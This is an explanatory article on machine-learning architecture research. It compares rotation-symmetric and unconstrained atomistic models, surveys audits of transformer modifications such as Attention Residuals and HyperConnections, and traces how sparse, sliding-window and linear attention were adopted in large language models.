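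Learning the symmetry takes extra passes, but developers may need them only once. Bigi and colleagues adapted a PET trained on a huge collection of materials to a dataset less than a thousandth the size. Adapting it took under a twentieth of the passes needed to train from scratch and produced half the error. They suggest that the network did not have to relearn how to handle rotations.

### When approximate symmetry fails

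Small violations of symmetry can completely change the result of a calculation. Titanium atoms can form a cubic crystal that is unstable at low temperature. In a perfectly symmetric model, the forces in this crystal cancel exactly, so a program that searches for the nearest stable arrangement leaves the crystal unchanged. In a test by Bigi and colleagues, PET's forces did not quite cancel, and the small remainder pushed the crystal into a different structure.

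That may be physically more sensible, because real cubic titanium is also unstable under those conditions. But it can mislead an automated program that relies on the symmetry being preserved. Bigi and colleagues ran the same kind of search on nearly 257,000 crystals. Software recognised the original symmetry in 70% of the results with a strict tolerance, and in 88% with one ten times looser. Users who know the symmetry in advance can enforce it during the search, and doing so solved the titanium problem.

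PET relaxes a second physical constraint for part of its training. A force is the slope of the energy, and a simulation conserves energy only if the model's forces satisfy this relation. Predicting forces directly is two to three times faster but does not guarantee that energy is conserved. With averaging over orientations, the largest PET had a heat-conduction error of 0.197 when it predicted forces directly, compared with 0.119 when it computed them from the energy. Bigi and colleagues therefore trained first with direct forces and then restored the constraint for the final stages. A structural prior can apparently help even when it is introduced late in training.

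### Where built-in symmetry can get in the way

Equivariant networks often have a restriction that physics does not require. Designers have to cap the order of the features, because the compute needed to combine them in a straightforward way grows with the sixth power of the highest order. Networks rarely carry features above order 4, although electron densities and related quantities can require order 6 or higher. Designers usually handle this by building high-order outputs from products of lower-order features.

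Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) show in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* that this can fail badly. They used slightly disturbed gold crystals, in which each atom's neighbours form a nearly regular pattern. This regularity makes the low-order features almost vanish, so products of those features contain little information. The team fitted MACE, an equivariant network, to one 64-atom structure and tested it on 99 others.

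MACE performed well when it carried features of the order it had to predict. When it had to build the answer from products of features, it could fit the training structure, but on new structures it often did no better than a model that always predicts zero. It could not fit orders too high for these products to reach. PET models of similar size handled every order, though the smallest needed a separate output stage for each. The smallest PET was also 1.7 times faster than a MACE of equal size that carried all the orders it needed.

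The symmetry was correct in these tests, but the cutoff that made it computationally practical was a wrong hard constraint. This weakens the claim that building in rotational symmetry cannot go wrong, which is true of the mathematics but not of every network that is practical to run.

Abbott and colleagues also trained PET to predict how molecules respond to electric and magnetic fields, and how their electrons are distributed. As they enlarged the network from 2.8 million to 64.9 million parameters, its prediction errors and symmetry violations fell on every task, except for a few single components. For the finest directional details of the electron density, however, the violations were still at least half as large as the remaining prediction error.

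The violations made little difference to most practical results. Across 7,184 molecules, the predicted infrared and Raman spectra had average match scores of 0.994 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect, and an equivariant MACE model scored 0.996. Failures were rare, but for 2,3,5,6-tetrafluoroaniline the Raman score ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on the molecule's orientation.

Averaging over orientations did not bring that spectrum closer to the correct one. The same was true of most of the poorly predicted spectra, many of which came from kinds of molecules that were rare in the training data. Abbott and colleagues conclude that visible symmetry violations are probably a symptom of poor data coverage, not the cause of the errors. If so, an equivariant network trained on the same examples would give an answer that is consistent across orientations but may still be wrong.

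The laboratory in Lausanne that develops PET also led both of these studies, so it had more reason to tune PET than to tune the competing models. This is less of a concern for the gold experiment, which identifies the mathematical reason for the failure and shows that the failure disappears when MACE uses enough orders.

### Equivariant models in 2026

Equivariant networks have improved as well. *EquiformerV3* (Liao, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) combines equivariant features with attention. As of April 2026, it had the best reported results on Matbench Discovery and two other large benchmarks of materials and catalysts. It ranked first on every measure in Matbench Discovery's combined score. A version of UMA, a large equivariant model from Meta, needed 22.6 times as much training time.

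EquiformerV3's heat-conduction error was 18% to 31% lower than eSEN's. If this is the same eSEN that Bigi and colleagues tested, EquiformerV3's error is between 0.117 and 0.139, compared with 0.119 for PET, so the best equivariant and unconstrained models are very close on this measure. Bigi and colleagues did not include EquiformerV3 in their comparison with other open models, so that comparison can't establish which approach leads overall.

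Part of the progress came from software. Merging redundant operations and compiling the code made the previous Equiformer 1.75 times faster to train at the same accuracy. Some of the extra training time for equivariant models therefore comes from immature code, which developers can improve without giving up the symmetry. Ordinary transformers were already better optimized because far more engineers have worked on making them fast.

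EquiformerV3 doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry either, because Liao and colleagues changed several components at once and added a second training task, in which the network learns to correct disturbed structures. Its results do show that an equivariant model can reach the highest accuracy at current scales, though PET comes close without equivariance.

### What would reconcile the results

The two sides would largely agree if directional detail mattered more than symmetry itself. High-order equivariant networks such as eSEN represent this detail with few parameters, so they do well when compute is limited. PET and the plain transformer can represent directional detail of any order, but they need more parameters and more passes over the data to learn to use it. The plain message-passing network in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study had neither advantage, which would explain why it fell so far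 behind.

On this account, exact symmetry still saves compute, but by a roughly constant factor, as it did for the colliding objects. The size of the saving in practice depends on the software and hardware. This account would also help explain why the plain transformer did well on energies and worse on forces, since an energy, unlike a force, has no direction.

None of these studies directly tests this explanation. Kreiman and colleagues measured scaling curves for their transformer, but compared it with eSEN at only one compute budget. Brehmer and colleagues compared two similar transformers across budgets, but on solid objects and only up to 10^19 operations. A decisive experiment would train closely matched attention networks on molecules, with and without the constraint, tune both, and increase the budget to perhaps 10^21 operations. It would report forces and energies separately and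 measure training time as well as operations.

If the symmetric network's lead kept growing in that experiment, the exponents of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh would be evidence about symmetry after all, and developers of large unconstrained models would be wasting more compute every year. If the lead stayed constant, the choice between symmetric and unconstrained models would depend on engineering and on whether users need exact symmetry, as they do in some calculations on crystals. A constant lead seems more likely, because the most closely matched comparison so far found no clear difference in exponents, but that comparison did not involve atoms.

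## Which changes to language-model architecture have lasted?

Text has no exact symmetry comparable to the rotation of a molecule, so designers of language models have had to rely on less certain assumptions. Before transformers, the main one was that a model should read text in order and keep what it has read in a memory of fixed size. Transformers dropped that assumption, and researchers have since proposed many changes to the transformer. Most of those tested under controlled conditions made little difference, and the ones that became standard assume rather little about language.

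### Recurrence

A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and updates it after every token. In the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the most common version before 2017, learned gates control what the network erases, stores and outputs. Because the summary doesn't grow with the text, the network has to discard most details of a long text before it is clear which ones matter. A transformer doesn't have to do this, because it can go back to any earlier token.

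In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs of up to 20 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million, tuning the learning rate for both. They then measured the compute each needed to reach the same loss, adjusted for the part that no model can remove. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at a loss of 3.4 and 29 times as much at 2.5. This multiplier grows as the models improve, which suggests that the two architectures have different scaling exponents. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a multiplier of about 77, close to an earlier estimate of 60.

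When Gundlach and colleagues undid four later improvements to the transformer (the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule), the scaling exponent hardly changed. Most of the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and the gains overlapped. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7.

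These models were tiny, and the LSTM was a plain single-layer one. A two-layer version did worse, but the tests did not include later recurrent designs. The result is good evidence against the recurrent networks of 2017 and weaker evidence against fixed-size memories in general, which have since returned in linear attention.

### Three audits

In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 changes to the transformer, using one codebase, one training recipe and a model of about 220 million parameters. Most of the reported gains disappeared or were too small to distinguish from chance. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five changes gave a meaningful improvement. To check whether poor tuning was to blame, Narang's team tried 25 settings for the Universal Transformer, which reuses one layer many times, and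 23 still did worse than the standard model.

Tay and colleagues compared models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best architecture changed with scale. A ranking of architectures at 220 million parameters is therefore a poor guide to which one to use at 10 billion.

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer changes and larger models. They tested 19 modifications, though they report 20 because they count the unmodified baseline. Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. They then retrained a selection at 3 billion parameters.

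Training the same model twice from different random starting values gives slightly different scores, so a small gain may be luck. To measure this variation, researchers trained the baseline three times. The runs averaged 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53% on 12 tasks, a standard deviation of 0.21 points. They then measured how many standard deviations every other score was from the baseline's mean. Softpick, a change that sets small attention weights to zero, scored 0.93 points above the mean, or 4.5 standard deviations.

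Testing many changes at once also makes false positives more likely. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 19 useless changes have a 62% chance of producing at least one. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Six changes passed the ordinary threshold, but only Softpick and HybridNorm passed the corrected one. At 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts.

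| Model | Validation loss | Average accuracy | Standard deviations from baseline | Accuracy at 3B, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 2.481 | 49.2% | +4.5 | +1.0 points |
| HybridNorm | – | 49.0% | +3.2 | training failed |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3% | 0 | 0 |
| HyperConnections (simplified) | – | 46.3% | −9.8 | training failed |
| Attention Residuals | 2.817 | 42.2% | −29.5 | −6.7 points |
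| Scalable softmax | 2.563 | 42.1% | −29.9 | training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | 2.547 | 32.2% | −77.7 | −18.0 points |

The correction is less strict than it looks, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. All three Softpick runs beat all three baseline runs, but a test that accounts for the small number of runs gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying that by 19 gives about 0.10, which would fail.

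The paper's title may still be too pessimistic. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and each had a larger lead than at 1.2 billion. However, the comparison at 3 billion used only one baseline run, so bad luck in that run could explain the pattern.

### Similar loss, worse answers

Two changes to attention raised the loss only slightly but lowered accuracy substantially, so loss alone was a poor guide to their quality. Sigmoid attention ended training with a loss 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average accuracy was 16 points lower. Scalable softmax had a loss 3.0% higher and scored 6 points lower.

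Loss averages over every token, and nearby words are often enough to predict the next one, so a model's loss can hide its failure at a task that depends on a skill needed for only a few tokens. Replacing standard softmax attention with sigmoid attention cut accuracy from 42% to nearly zero on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Softmax forces a token's attention weights to sum to one, so more weight on one word means less on the others, while sigmoid attention scores each word separately. Zhao and colleagues think separate scoring spreads attention too thinly to pick out a single important word.

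Some details of the audit are inconsistent. It reports drops of 3 to 8 points on the other 11 tasks, but even with LAMBADA included, those figures allow an average drop of at most 11 points. Its version of scalable softmax also seems to contain a mistake. According to the paper's appendix, it begins by multiplying attention scores by about 8, while the baseline divides them by 8, and the paper treats these as equivalent. That could explain why the model did badly, but its loss was still a poor guide to how badly it did.

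### Attention Residuals

Two of the changes that failed the audit now appear, in some form, in very large models. Both alter the residual connection, through which each layer adds its output to a running total:

h_l = h_(l−1) + f(h_(l−1))

Every layer therefore receives the plain sum of the token's initial vector and all earlier outputs. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI replaced this sum with a weighted average:

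h_l = Σ α_i v_i, with α_i proportional to exp(w_l · norm(v_i))

Here v_i is an earlier layer's output, norm rescales it to a standard size, and w_l is a learned vector for layer l. The block version uses fewer computing resources by adding up outputs within groups of layers and applying the weights to about eight group totals.

The method lowered the loss of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, at all five sizes tested. By the fitted curves, the block version matched a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. The curves' exponents were almost identical (0.057 and 0.058), so the gain is in the constant factor. In a larger run, with 48 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the block version matched or beat the standard model on all 15 benchmarks.

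Moonshot then used the method in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes how K3 divides its 93 layers into eight blocks, so that each layer has at most nine sources to draw from. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 converts compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, but this figure covers all the changes in architecture, data and training. The 1.25 from the controlled test is therefore the better estimate of what Attention Residuals contribute.

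The audit found the opposite effect, and the two set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Kimi's scaling tests | The audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | mixture of experts, 194 to 528 million parameters in use per token | ordinary transformer, 1.2 and 3 billion parameters |
| Training tokens | 39 to 119 billion | 23 billion |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0020 to 0.0030 | 0.0003 |
| Starting value of w | zero | random, with standard deviation 0.02 |
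| Division of scores by the square root of the vector length | no | yes |
| Change in loss from the full version | 1.1% to 1.7% lower | 13% higher |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the method may help only in large mixture-of-experts models. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since Kimi's gains appear even with 194 million active parameters. A lack of tuning for the new method doesn't explain it either, because the Kimi team kept the settings they had chosen for the standard model.

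The division in the audit's version may be more to blame than the starting value of w. *Attention Residuals* requires w to start at zero so that training begins with equal weights on all sources, but the division shrinks the audit's initial random scores to about 0.02, so its weights begin almost equal anyway. Later in training, the division still makes every score 45 times smaller for vectors of length 2,048. With a learning rate roughly a tenth of Kimi's, the layers would then take much longer to learn which sources to weight more heavily. This is a guess, and rerunning the audit without the division would test it.

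Zhao and colleagues write that their code matches the published equation line by line, but that equation contains no such division. In Kimi's experiments, every variant of Attention Residuals beat the standard model, including several that were deliberately weakened. A 13% increase in loss is so far outside the range of those results that it seems more likely to come from an unsuitable implementation or training recipe than from a useless method.

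### HyperConnections

HyperConnections replace the single running total with several parallel ones, called streams. If X holds all the streams, each layer F updates them as

X_(l+1) = B X_l + C F(A X_l)

Matrix A mixes the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the old streams with each other. Repeated mixing can amplify the signal. If each of 60 layers amplified it by 5%, it would end up almost 19 times as large. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by requiring that B have no negative entries and that each of its rows and columns sum to one, so every new stream begins as a weighted average of the old ones.

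The Chinese company DeepSeek uses this constrained form in its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that unconstrained HyperConnections often became unstable when the developers stacked many layers. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens.

In their audit, Zhao and colleagues tested a much simpler version. It keeps the ordinary running total, adds a slowly changing average of layer outputs, and leaves out both A and B. They disclose this and explain that their shared code could not access the layers' inputs. Their result is therefore evidence about a two-stream simplification, and only weak evidence about the original method or DeepSeek's.

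Zhao and colleagues also write that DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, used HyperConnections. This appears to be wrong, because *DeepSeek-V4* lists a constrained version of HyperConnections among the upgrades over V3 and says that it strengthens "conventional residual connections". The audit uses the V3 claim to argue that HyperConnections may need large scale, but the Kimi team found that a constrained version helped at all five of their much smaller sizes. At the largest of these, the loss was 1.719 for the standard model, 1.694 for constrained HyperConnections and 1.693 for block Attention Residuals. This is fairly good evidence that the constrained version works, since the Kimi team had no reason to favor a rival method.

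Other developers have followed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with block Attention Residuals. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists several recent models with four-stream HyperConnections, including Hy4 from Tencent, whose researchers wrote the audit.

### What a small untuned test can settle

Developers can use a test like the audit's to find out whether a change works when dropped into an existing model without further adjustment. This is useful because a method that needs its own recipe takes more work to adopt. A success is more informative than a failure, because the settings favour the baseline. A failure may only reflect the recipe, as it did for one of the modifications that Chen and colleagues tested.

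Such a test also can't rule out benefits at greater depth or with far more data. Narang's team and Zhao's each showed that most changes are not robust, easy improvements, though many may still be useful. For Attention Residuals and HyperConnections, the developers' own controlled comparisons are better evidence.

A large developer's adoption of an architectural change is weak evidence by itself that the change helps. Developers usually change many things at once and rarely retrain a trillion-parameter model to find out which changes helped.

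### What became standard

Five components appear in most current language models with published designs. They differ in how much they assume about language:

| Component | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | add each layer's output to a running total | nothing about language; they ease optimisation |
| Normalisation | rescales vectors to a standard size | nothing about language; it eases optimisation |
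| Rotary positions | make attention depend on the distance between tokens | that relative position matters more than absolute position |
| Gated layers | let one part of a layer scale another | nothing specific to language; they let layers compute products |
| Mixture of experts | sends each token through a few of many sub-networks | that each token needs only a small part of the model |

Training adjusts a network by passing an error signal backwards through its layers. If each layer shrank the signal by 10%, less than 0.003% of it would reach the bottom of a 100-layer network. Residual connections give the signal a path around each layer, and *mHC-lite* (2026) credits them with making very deep networks trainable. They were first used in image recognition, which is further evidence that they encode nothing specific to text.

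Normalisation also keeps numbers in a workable range, but its placement matters. HybridNorm normalises the total after the residual addition in half of its sub-layers, whereas the baseline normalises each sub-layer's input. The change looked good at 1.2 billion parameters but failed at 3 billion.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates parts of each token's vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position. When attention compares tokens 9 and 12, their positions affect the result only through the three-token gap, so attention compares tokens 109 and 112 in the same way. This is the clearest assumption about language in the table, though it would suit many other sequences, and developers are already weakening it. Many recent models use RoPE only in layers that attend to nearby text. Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3 has no position encoding. K3 still gets order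 information from its linear attention layers, which process the text in sequence, so the assumption has moved to another part of the architecture.

Gated layers multiply two transformed copies of their input together, so that one can amplify or suppress parts of the other. Their advantage seems small. In the audit, an ungated layer with the same number of parameters scored 0.5 points higher than the gated baseline, though the difference was not significant after the correction. Developers may keep using gated layers partly out of habit.

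Mixture of experts (MoE) has the clearest economic rationale. A small router scores the sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token to the few that score highest. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are active. Using all 2.8 trillion for every token would take about 27 times as much compute. Based on earlier studies, however, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that MoE saves only about a factor of 2 over an ordinary model of equal quality, because an inactive parameter adds less to quality than an active one. Every model above 33 billion parameters that Raschka's gallery lists for September to November 2026 uses MoE.

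The designers of an MoE model don't decide what each expert should know. In its first few layers, DeepSeek-V4 assigns tokens to experts by a fixed formula based on the token's identity, rather than a learned one. The built-in assumption is therefore mostly about saving computation: a model can store much more than it needs to use at any one time.

### Older structure in new models

Some stronger assumptions have also returned, usually as additions to attention. Several models in Raschka's gallery use short convolutions. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model applies them over four tokens at a time. Tay and colleagues found that convolutions scaled badly when they replaced attention, but in these models attention is still present and can capture what the convolutions miss.

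Meituan's 1.6-trillion-parameter model stores about 135 billion parameters in tables indexed by short sequences of tokens. This revives the idea behind n-gram models, which predicted words from counts of short phrases before neural networks replaced them. The design builds in the assumption that many phrases have a meaning worth storing whole, which is more specific to language than any assumption in the standard components.

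The Universal Transformer's central idea, applying the same layers repeatedly, has also returned. GLM-5.4, a model of about 750 billion parameters announced in November 2026, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, and Nvidia has released a 4-billion-parameter model that repeats a block of 20 layers. Both share weights across only part of their depth, whereas the Universal Transformer shared them throughout. Raschka's gallery describes these designs but doesn't test them, so it is too early to say whether the revival will last.

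## Why did cheaper forms of attention fail at first and then return?

Full attention lets each token draw on every earlier one, which takes a great deal of computation on long texts. In 2019, researchers began proposing forms of attention that need less computation, but developers of large language models mostly kept full attention until about 2025. Many have since switched. MiniMax, a Chinese company, adopted one of these forms, dropped it and adopted another within 18 months.

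### Why the cost grows with the square of the length

With full attention, a model compares each token with itself and every token before it. A text of N tokens therefore takes N(N + 1)/2 comparisons, so making it 1,000 times longer multiplies the comparisons by about a million.

How much this matters depends on what else the model computes. The estimates below use the dimensions of a 41-layer model with 6 billion active parameters from *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

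| Length in tokens | Comparisons per attention head | Attention compute, relative to the rest of the model | Memory for past tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 6% | 84 MB |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 56 times as much | 84 GB |

The last column shows the size of the key-value cache. In each layer, the model stores a key and a value for every token so it doesn't have to recompute them. The key is a vector used to determine whether the token is relevant, and the value is the information the token passes on.

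Attention takes up only about 5% of the compute at 1,000 tokens, so a more efficient form could save at most that much. The share grows with length, and at a million tokens attention takes up almost all the compute.

### What each cheaper form assumes

Sliding-window attention assumes that nearby tokens matter most. Each token can attend only to a fixed window of the most recent tokens, so the computation per token stops growing once the text is longer than the window. Information can still travel further by passing through several layers, up to 7,680 tokens with a 128-token window and 60 layers.

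Sparse attention assumes that only a few earlier tokens matter for each new token, wherever they are in the sequence. The model selects a subset of the earlier tokens and applies ordinary attention to it. The model still has to store all of them, because a later token may depend on a different subset.

Linear attention assumes that everything useful about the past fits in a state of fixed size. The simplest version keeps a matrix S and updates it after each token:

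S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

Here k_t and v_t are the new token's key and value. To read from the state, the layer multiplies it by a query vector q, which gives the sum of all past values, each weighted by how closely its key matches q. The work and memory per token stay the same however long the text is.

The drawback is that the stored values interfere with each other. If the query exactly matches the key of token 3, the layer returns that token's value plus a portion of every other value whose key overlaps with token 3's. When each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be perpendicular to each other, so some overlap is unavoidable beyond 128 tokens. With keys in random directions, the interference after 1,000 tokens would be nearly three times as large as the value itself. Training produces better keys than that, but the layer still cannot keep a separate record of every token.

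codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes the state S of each head in Kimi K3's linear layers as a 128 × 128 matrix. That matrix holds 16,384 numbers, about as many as a full-attention head of the same width stores for 64 tokens.

### The first wave, 2019 to 2021

The best-known early methods made these assumptions in different ways. Reformer, from 2020, used random projections to sort tokens into buckets and let each token attend mainly to others in its bucket. Linformer, also from 2020, compressed all the keys and values in a text into a fixed number of combinations. Performer approximated the weights of full attention with random features, which let it use a fixed-size state.

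In late 2020 Yi Tay, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues published the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six tasks with inputs of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The standard transformer averaged 54.4, compared with 51.4 for both Performer and Linformer and 50.7 for Reformer. BigBird, which combined local windows with a few tokens that could attend to the whole text, scored slightly higher than the transformer, at 55.0. On texts of 4,000 bytes, Performer ran more than five times as fast as the transformer.

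These results look encouraging, but the benchmark used small models trained separately on each task, so it didn't test whether a large language model could do without full attention. When Tay and colleagues later compared how architectures scale, Performer improved much less with size than the standard transformer.

The possible savings were also small. GPT-3, released in 2020, handled 2,048 tokens at a time, a length at which attention takes up little of a large model's compute. Developers had little reason to accept a worse model to save a few percent of compute. They generally neglected more efficient forms of attention, though GPT-3 partly used them, alternating full attention with sparse layers that covered nearby tokens.

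### FlashAttention made the exact method faster

In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues removed much of the remaining incentive to replace full attention by introducing FlashAttention, a faster way to compute it. A graphics chip has a small, fast memory and a large, slower one. Standard software wrote the whole table of attention weights to the slow memory and then read it back. FlashAttention processes the table in small blocks inside the fast memory and keeps running totals, so it gets the exact result without storing the whole table.

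In FlashAttention, the number of operations still grows with the square of the sequence length, but the extra memory grows only in proportion to the length. Dao's team used it to train GPT-2 about three times as fast as with a common existing implementation. Many approximate methods had reduced the number of operations without running faster, because moving data took most of the time.

Linear attention becomes faster than full attention once texts are long enough. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work that puts this crossover at about 8,000 tokens. The models of 2020 to 2022 mostly handled shorter texts, so full attention was a sensible choice for them.

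### MiniMax tries linear attention and drops it

MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers and full attention in the eighth. MiniMax-M1, released in June, kept this design. In October, MiniMax released M2 with full attention in all 62 layers.

Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* By Sun's account, the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at larger scale it showed clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts in sequence. The team designed a cheaper test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But they didn't know whether that test would predict performance at larger scales, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Sun gives no figures for the deficit,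 so outsiders can't judge how large it was.

The linear layers also caused practical problems. They were more sensitive to rounding errors, and M1 had serious trouble with precision during reinforcement learning. Software for running them lacked prefix caching, which lets a model reuse earlier work when a new request begins with the same text. Coding agents resend the same growing history, so the lack of caching can outweigh the theoretical saving. Kimi reports that over 90% of its coding traffic reuses stored work.

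One possible cause of the reasoning deficit is the type of linear attention. MiniMax used Lightning Attention, which multiplies the old state by a fixed number γ before adding each new token:

S_t = γ S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

If γ is 0.99, a token's contribution falls below 1% after about 460 more tokens, however important it was. Different heads have different values of γ, but no head can change its value for a particular token. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Ling 2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, also uses Lightning Attention in seven of every eight layers, according to Raschka.

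### The sliding-window test

MiniMax also tried replacing some of M2's full-attention layers with sliding-window layers. The scores below come from *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The last three rows are for fine-tuned models.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| The same task in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
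| Translating a rare language with a reference text in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service, telecoms (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The windows hurt performance only slightly on short texts but a lot on some long ones. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, says the result is not a simple win for full attention, since the hybrid did better on several tests after fine-tuning.

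The fall from 90 to 72 in the M2 report isn't evidence about linear attention, and it may not be strong evidence against sliding windows either. MiniMax trained the model with full attention, then converted it to sliding windows by training it further on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Sun says that the attention heads that find and copy distant information form early in training, and that later training can hardly change them. Putting a window on one of those heads during conversion disables it.

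Models trained with sliding windows from the start seem to do better. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes sliding-window hybrids that matched or beat full attention. Xiaomi credits a learned setting that lets an attention head give every token little weight. Without it, models learn to put the weight they don't need on the first few tokens, which eventually fall outside the window. Sun says this problem did not cause M2's failure, which makes the late conversion a likelier explanation.

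### How short tests hide the damage

Standard tests can easily miss what a restriction on attention takes away. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) limited attention in every layer of existing models to 64 tokens, including the first four of the text. Without retraining, the models kept 99% of their average score on six common multiple-choice tests.

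Performance collapsed when the models had to write out solutions. One 7-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 75.6% to zero, and a window of 512 tokens raised it only to 41.7%.

The restricted models still matched or beat most models that other researchers had converted to linear attention. With a 512-token window, they had the best average on mathematics and coding for every model tested. The comparison left out hybrids with some full-attention layers, so it provides little evidence about the designs that large developers use. The results do support Sun's complaint that evaluation was the real bottleneck, because a team relying on the six short tests would have concluded that a 64-token window barely hurt performance.

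### MiniMax-M3 learns what to select

MiniMax returned to cheaper attention with M3 in 2026, this time using sparse attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 57 of M3's 60 layers use it. For each token, such a layer works as follows:

1. A small extra component, the indexer, scores every earlier token for relevance.
2. The layer divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and gives each block the score of its best token.
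3. It keeps 16 blocks, always including the current one. Each group of heads makes its own selection.
4. The heads apply ordinary attention to the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048 in all.

The indexer's choice of the top 16 blocks is a yes-or-no decision for each block, so the usual training signal can't pass through it. Lai and colleagues instead train the indexer to reproduce the weights that the main attention gives to the selected tokens. At the start of training, the main attention covers the whole text, so the indexer has good examples to learn from before it controls the selection.

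Lai and colleagues compared this design with full attention in models of 109 billion parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. The training losses were almost identical. On general knowledge, the sparse model scored 67.2 and the full-attention model scored 67.0. On retrieval from 32,000 tokens, they scored 77.5 and 75.0 respectively.

They also converted a model trained with full attention to sparse attention, much as MiniMax had done in the sliding-window test. At 128,000 tokens, the converted model averaged 72.1 on a set of retrieval tasks, compared with 72.0 for full attention. Its score on finding common words fell by 1.4 points, whereas M2's had fallen by 18 on a similar task. This is probably because sparse attention selects tokens by content, so heads that had learned to find distant information could still do so.

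The task in that test closest to multi-hop reasoning was following a chain of variable assignments, where the score fell from 97.8 to 96.8. The small drop is reassuring, but the task is much simpler than the complex reasoning that had exposed the problem in MiniMax's earlier hybrid. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in long-context retrieval remains.

At a million tokens, the design cuts attention compute by a factor of 28.4. The measured speedups are smaller (14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for generating text) because selecting and gathering blocks also takes time.

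The cost still grows with the square of the length, because the indexer scores every earlier token. For N tokens, the operations per layer are

full attention: 16,384 N²

sparse attention: 512 N² + 67 million × N

These coefficients assume index vectors of 128 numbers, which reproduces the reported factor of 28.4. The indexer then accounts for almost nine-tenths of the remaining attention compute at a million tokens. Sparse attention greatly reduces the quadratic part of the compute but does not remove it, so the saving can never exceed a factor of 32.

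### Kimi and Qwen return to linear layers

While MiniMax was releasing M2 with full attention, Moonshot AI reported that its new model was the first linear hybrid to beat full attention in fair comparisons (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Kimi Linear*). The model has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, and combines 20 linear layers with 7 full-attention layers.

After both models were trained with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens, the hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the full-attention model scored 47.2. On retrieval from 128,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 84.3 and the full-attention model scored 81.3. The hybrid also needed up to 75% less cache memory, since only about a quarter of its layers keep a cache. With a million tokens of context, it generated text up to six times as fast as the full-attention model.

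*Kimi Linear* says that linear attention used to do worse than full attention even on short texts, and credits two changes with narrowing the gap. One is a learned rate of forgetting. The other is the delta rule, which corrects an existing entry in the state instead of adding a new value on top of it. An earlier design called Gated DeltaNet combines them:

S_t = α_t S_(t−1)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

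The part in brackets removes some of what the state already holds for the key k_t, and the last term writes the new value in its place. The model computes α_t, which controls forgetting, and β_t, which controls the strength of the correction, from the current token. Kimi's version, Kimi Delta Attention, learns a separate rate of forgetting for each row of the state. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports an independent test in which replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points.

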